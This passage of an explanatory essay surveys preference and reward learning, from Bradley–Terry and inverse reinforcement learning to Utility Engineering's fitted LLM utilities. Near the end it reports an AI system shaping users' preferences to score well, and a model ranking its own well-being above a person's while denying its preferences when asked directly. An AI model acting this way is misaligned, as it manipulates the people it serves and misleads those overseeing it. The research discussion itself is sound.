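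Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain. They trained a chatbot with a general preference model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with reference answers. The chatbot won 56.51% of the time after a correction for length, compared with 41.92% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But they also changed the training method to treat each part of the score separately and correct the balance if one part began to dominate. When they used general preference models with two existing training methods, the corrected win rate was 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points lower than with Bradley–Terry models in all four comparisons. The uncorrected win rate was higher in all four, but the answers were also longer. So most of the improvement probably came from the new training method, and the results don't show that representing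 cycles helped.

### The case for a single number

A single utility function can be wrong and still predict better than a more accurate kind of model that has too little data. In the earlier example of a person whose answers did not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the closest fit predicted that she would choose B over C 93% of the time, when the truth was 90%. Estimating each pair's proportion separately would avoid this error, but with 100 answers about B and C, the estimate would typically be off by 3 percentage points too. For 1,000 flats, the learner would need about 50 million answers to be as accurate on every pair with a similar proportion. With a utility function, every answer about B improves the predictions about all the other flats. General preference models also share information between pairs, but they have more numbers to estimate.

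A utility function also identifies a best option in any finite set, or several that tie for best. If preferences form a cycle, every option in it loses to another, and a trader could profit from this, as in the money pump described earlier.

Researchers who use general preference models usually look for a mixture of options instead of a single winner. Huang and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no alternative beats more than half the time. For Kim, Lee and Max, this means drawing lots, with an equal chance for each flat. That may be the fairest solution for three people who disagree. It is less helpful to one person whose preferences form a cycle, because whichever flat she draws, she will like one of the others more.

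## What do choices reveal about human values?

A single choice from a menu implies several comparisons. If the person looking for a flat could have had any of A, B, C and D, and she rents B, the learner gets three constraints:

u(B) ≥ u(A), u(B) ≥ u(C) and u(B) ≥ u(D)

A choice from n options gives n − 1 constraints, because the chosen option must have at least as much utility as each of the others. Choosing flat B over A, C and D therefore gives three. If utility is a weighted average of space and closeness, the weight w on space must be between 1/4 and 4/7 to satisfy them. The constraints don't determine the order of A, C and D. They are also weaker than strict preferences such as B ≻ A, because someone who is indifferent between the flats still has to choose one. A utility function that gives every flat the same number satisfies all three.

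Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, applied this idea to decisions under uncertainty. The learner knows which actions were available and how likely each result was, and assumes that the agent maximized expected utility. For example, suppose the person could sign for A or apply for B, with an even chance of getting it. If she fails, she can still have C or D. She applies, is unlucky, and takes D. Her plan was therefore at least as good as signing for A, and D is at least as good as C:

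0.5 × u(B) + 0.5 × u(D) ≥ u(A) and u(D) ≥ u(C)

With the weighted average, w must now be between 1/3 and 8/15. Her decisions limit what her utilities can be but don't determine them, so Chajewska and colleagues combine the constraints with a prior distribution over utility functions.

### Inferring rewards from actions

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and the agent looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

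Every observed action adds inequalities. If the agent takes action a* in state s, then a* must lead to at least as much future reward as any other action a:

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent collects from there on if it follows its policy. V is a sum of rewards with known multipliers, so the inequalities are again linear.

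Suppose a courier in a lobby walks down a corridor to an office instead of stepping into the café next door, and her trip ends at whichever place she reaches. With a discount factor of 0.9,

R(corridor) + 0.9 × R(office) ≥ R(café)

Rewards of 0 for the corridor, 10 for the office and 5 for the café satisfy the inequalities. So does a reward of 1 for the corridor and 0 for everything else, which would mean that she values only being in the corridor. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

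Ng and Russell therefore also look for rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, much like the large-margin method for comparisons. They penalize large rewards in a way that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. A later approach, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose a course of action with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward. This removes the problem with zero rewards, because a courier with no preferences would go to the café about as often as to the office, so zero rewards are a poor fit for a courier who goes to the office every day.

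### Comparing behaviour instead of demonstrating it

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can do the task. People can often recognize good behaviour that they could not produce, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used such judgments to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. People compared pairs of short segments of behaviour. A neural network learned a reward for each step, on the assumption that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher total. The agent learned to maximize that reward. Researchers later applied the method to language models by treating a whole answer as one action.

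Developers still used this basic design in 2025 and 2026, usually with Bradley–Terry training, though some used DPO instead. AI judges sometimes replaced people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that most of this training still involves single-step decisions, so a judge evaluates one answer at a time rather than a long conversation as a whole.

### From choice to value

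A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor guide to what they value. To get from "she rented B" to "B is the best flat for her by her own standards", the learner has to assume that

- she knew what the options were
- she chose according to her preferences
- her preferences reflect what she values.

Each of these can fail while the others hold.

### Choosing with false beliefs

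Suppose the person picks A over D because an advertisement gave D's closeness to work as 3 when it is really 6. A learner that uses the true features will infer that 2 + 6w ≥ 6 − 2w, so w is at least 1/2. But she was comparing A with a flat that scores 4 for space and 3 for closeness. The correct constraint is 2 + 6w ≥ 3 + w, or w ≥ 1/5, which adds nothing to what she had already said, so her choice doesn't show whether she would prefer A to D if she knew D's true closeness.

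The learner can avoid this if it is given her beliefs, but usually it has to infer them too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that estimates someone's beliefs and preferences together. In one example, a man walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. If he thought the shop was open, he was probably on his way there and likes noodles, but if he knew it was closed, his route is no evidence of whether he likes them.

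Both explanations fit the walk equally well, so the learner keeps a probability for each combination of beliefs and preferences. More observations can help distinguish them. If he takes the same route the next day, when he must know that the shop is closed, it becomes less likely that he is going there for noodles.

### Giving in to temptation

People can also choose something they would rather not have chosen, even when they know exactly what the options are. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats her behaviour as nearly optimal will conclude that she wants to smoke, and still predict her behaviour very well.

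They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice and a donut 6. The donut shop is on the way to the café, two steps before it.

| Where Alice is | Discounted value of the donut | Discounted value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps from the donut shop | 6/6 = 1 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
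| One step from the donut shop | 6/2 = 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

Alice sets out for the café but ends up eating a donut. Evans and colleagues call her a Naive agent because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. A Sophisticated agent with the same preferences would foresee the change and take a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

A learner that assumes Alice's errors are ordinary random noise would count her donut as evidence that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues built a learner that also uses the path she took. In their version, Alice walks past a nearer branch of the same donut shop, which is hard to explain if she simply wanted a donut. The most likely explanations are that she is Naive and values the café somewhat more, or that her choices are very noisy.

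In one test, an agent went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The learner gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version of the learner that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. When the researchers showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result doesn't confirm that most people would draw this conclusion.

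A second experiment gives clearer support. The researchers told 120 people that the agent knew everything about the restaurants, and showed them earlier trips that suggested the agent liked the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the agent's path. But another group, who had no such background and explained the paths in their own words, mentioned false beliefs and a plain preference for one shop more often than temptation.

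These experiments compare the learner's inferences with people's guesses about an imaginary agent, whose preferences nobody can check. They also assume that Alice's preference from a distance is her real one. Most people would probably agree in the case of the smoker, but the assumption is less obvious for someone who plans to work all evening and then goes out with friends.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

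Even a well-informed person without any temptations may answer a different question from the one the learner has in mind. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare segments of behaviour by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspected that people look at how good the decisions were instead. They measure this by regret, which for predictable environments is

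regret = V(start) − (total reward + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could still collect from that point on.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination. Each step has a reward of −1, except the last, which has a reward of 50, so V(start) is 50 − 4 = 46. We can compare two steps toward the destination with two steps away from it.

| Segment | Total reward | V(end) | Regret |
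|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | 48 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 44 | 4 |

Someone who judges by total reward is indifferent between the two segments, but someone who judges by regret chooses the first with 98% probability under the logistic link.

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards in dollars. After removing those who misunderstood it, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted comparisons not used to fit it, using the same logarithmic loss as Bradley–Terry training. Guessing had a loss of 0.69, total reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave. Regret was the better model but still left most of the variation unexplained.

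With sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model did. With 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model. Without those, it did worse than driving at random.

A learner that assumes the wrong model of how people choose can misinterpret correct answers. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, it will learn how much worse each step is than the best available step, rather than the step's reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. For the van, the learned "reward" would be 0 for every step towards the destination and −2 for every step away. These values work while the destination stays the same, but if it moved, the van would still go to the old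 address.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognize the best decision, which is harder in a game they have just learned. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, training people to use a particular preference model changed how they judged. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only for some of the models tested. Developers could use these effects to get answers that suit their algorithm. The effects also mean that a learned reward function partly reflects the instructions people received.

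In most language model training, each segment is a single answer, so total reward and regret don't differ. They could differ again as developers train agents on long tasks. A judge would then have to decide whether to reward an agent for a reckless shortcut that happened to work.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people's preferences can be easier to infer from decisions made under uncertainty than from decisions made with full information. If a traveller has a perfectly reliable negative test for a dangerous disease, nobody would quarantine him, however they weigh freedom against public health. If he has symptoms and no test result, people who weigh the two differently will make different decisions.

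Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the cost of missing a heart attack, so that the two add up to 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

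q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c

The doctor's threshold for treatment is therefore c. If she treats patients with a 30% probability of a heart attack but not those with 20%, then c is between 0.2 and 0.3, and she considers a missed heart attack between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If q were always 0 or 1, she would make the same decisions for every c between 0 and 1, and the learner would find out nothing about the trade-off.

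The number of decisions the learner needs is proportional to 1/(p × ε), where ε is the acceptable error and p measures how many cases fall near the threshold. Doubling the number of decisions therefore halves the error, but a few borderline cases may help locate the threshold more than a thousand obvious ones. Choices between lotteries reveal the spacing of utilities for the same reason.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that the learner can sometimes recover c from a doctor who makes systematic mistakes, for example because she ignores some of the test results. The learner must know how likely a heart attack really is for each patient, and the doctor must use the remaining information as well as possible. If she overestimates the risk, she will treat patients whose true risk is low, and the learner will infer that she worries more about missed heart attacks than she does.

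### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

All of these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't avoid such assumptions by working out from behaviour alone how people make mistakes.

One model describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns that into actions. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R), and many pairs of planners and rewards produce the same policy. Here are three explanations of the choices B over A and A over C.

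| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| B most, then A, then C | She takes the flat she likes more |
| C most, then A, then B | She takes the flat she likes less |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed rule that picks B over A and A over C |

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation, and the three explanations still make identical predictions. For any reward function, there is some planner that turns it into her behaviour. They add that whatever an AI system does on her behalf, the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function the system cannot rule out.

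The second and third explanations seem absurd, and scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. The surprising part of the argument is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it:

1. Any explanation can be run to produce her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
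2. The fixed rule is just that description with "she wants nothing" added, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the rewards and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the explanation in which she always takes what she likes less is about as short as the sensible one.
4. The sensible explanation has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are, so it is probably longer than the fixed rule.

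A full account of a real person's preferences would be very long. In one experiment on anchoring, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include details like these.

The argument about reversal is the most secure, since it holds in any programming language that can express a minus sign briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgments about what counts as rational vary between cultures, and even within the same person on different occasions. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but they would already have to know the explanation.

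### Adding assumptions

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This is enough to rule out the interpretation that someone always takes the flat she likes less.

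*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more specific assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. A habit, for example, can be a sensible way to avoid planning the same thing every day. The learner can then expect more mistakes in hard or hurried decisions, and give more weight to decisions that someone thought about for a long time.

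Resource rationality rules out a reversed planner by assuming that people use their limited resources to get what they want. The limits on thinking are not enough by themselves, because someone could work out the best flat she has time to find and then avoid it. So resource rationality is a normative assumption and doesn't refute the theorem. It is useful because it replaces a long list of separate biases with one principle that researchers can test. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and doubted that anyone could carry it out in practice. They also objected that some versions wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

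We could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is behaving as if he has that pair. She calls. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. We can't tell which from the call alone, but her reasoning would be different in each case. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

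This only works if we know what the parts of the program stand for. A variable called "probability of winning" might contain something else, and a human brain has no labels. Asking Alice has a similar difficulty, because her answer is also behaviour that we have to interpret. Her answer helps if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. This assumption is reasonable in many situations, but perhaps not during a poker game.

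### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if the learner could separate preferences from mistakes, it still wouldn't have found what people value, because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. The person looking for a flat may want to live close to work so that she can have dinner with her children. If she starts working from home, she will no longer care about living close to work, although her values have not changed. A learner that has inferred only w will keep recommending flats near her office.

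One proposed model of decisions has three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness. She then weighs these standards against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. A utility function represents only the result of the weighing. It omits her reasons, so it gives little guidance when circumstances change. It also can't represent incomparable options, which might include poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom.

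A defender of preferences can accept most of this and reply that closeness to work was the wrong feature. If the learner described flats by how much time they leave for family, the same utility function would fit her choices before and after she changed jobs. The defender can also aim for the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought longer, rather than the ones they have now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this handles changes that come from learning.

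Some critics think inferring values from choices fails when the values change. Someone may come to prefer a limited life because she has never been offered anything else, or acquire new tastes through an addiction, and neither her old preferences nor her new ones are simply a better-informed version of the other. The problem is worse if the AI system can influence the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences could do well by shaping those preferences. For instance, a film recommender could make its users easier to please.

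Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected agree on these standards. They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators who compare a language model's answers usually say which one follows the instructions better or is less harmful, not which one they would enjoy more. They are judging how good an answer is as an example of its kind, so a reward model trained on their judgments represents a standard rather than anyone's personal preferences.

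This changes what the comparisons are about more than it changes the mathematics. The learner still has to fit numbers to judgments, and annotators can misunderstand a standard or apply it inconsistently. A standard can also conflict with what a user wants, and someone has to decide which should prevail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to a learned reward function for a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people will usually trade off price, quality and time.

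### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI systems' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose one outcome from each pair by answering "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers into probabilities and fitted Thurstone's model, with a mean and a variance for each outcome.

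A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly selected sets of three outcomes. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. In a result that recalls Alice and the donut, a hyperbolic discount curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later, while an exponential curve did not.

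The most disturbing results concern trade-offs between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people with the formula

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and calculated how many people in one country had the same utility as one person in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

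These exchange rates depend heavily on the formula. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If a is 0.1 and the difference in b is 0.23, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. But if each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model would favour one country over the other in only 56% of choices between equal numbers of people. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference in a model whose choices depend little on the number of people. Distinguishing this from a strong preference requires the choice probabilities as well as the exchange rate.

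Fitting a utility function also doesn't show that it would stay the same if the questions changed. Asking each question in both orders cancels out a model's habit of choosing the first option, but makes the model look indifferent. Forcing a choice hides cases where the model has no preference, as it does with people. In two later studies, *The Coin Flip Judge?* and Anand's, AI judges were not fully consistent, but they were judging the quality of answers, so this is only indirect evidence about preferences between outcomes. A direct test would refit the utilities with reworded questions and a "no preference" option, and check whether the exchange rates stayed the same.

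It is also unclear how closely a model follows its fitted utilities outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict a substantial share of answers. The study's models date from early 2025 or before, so the particular values it found may not apply to current models.
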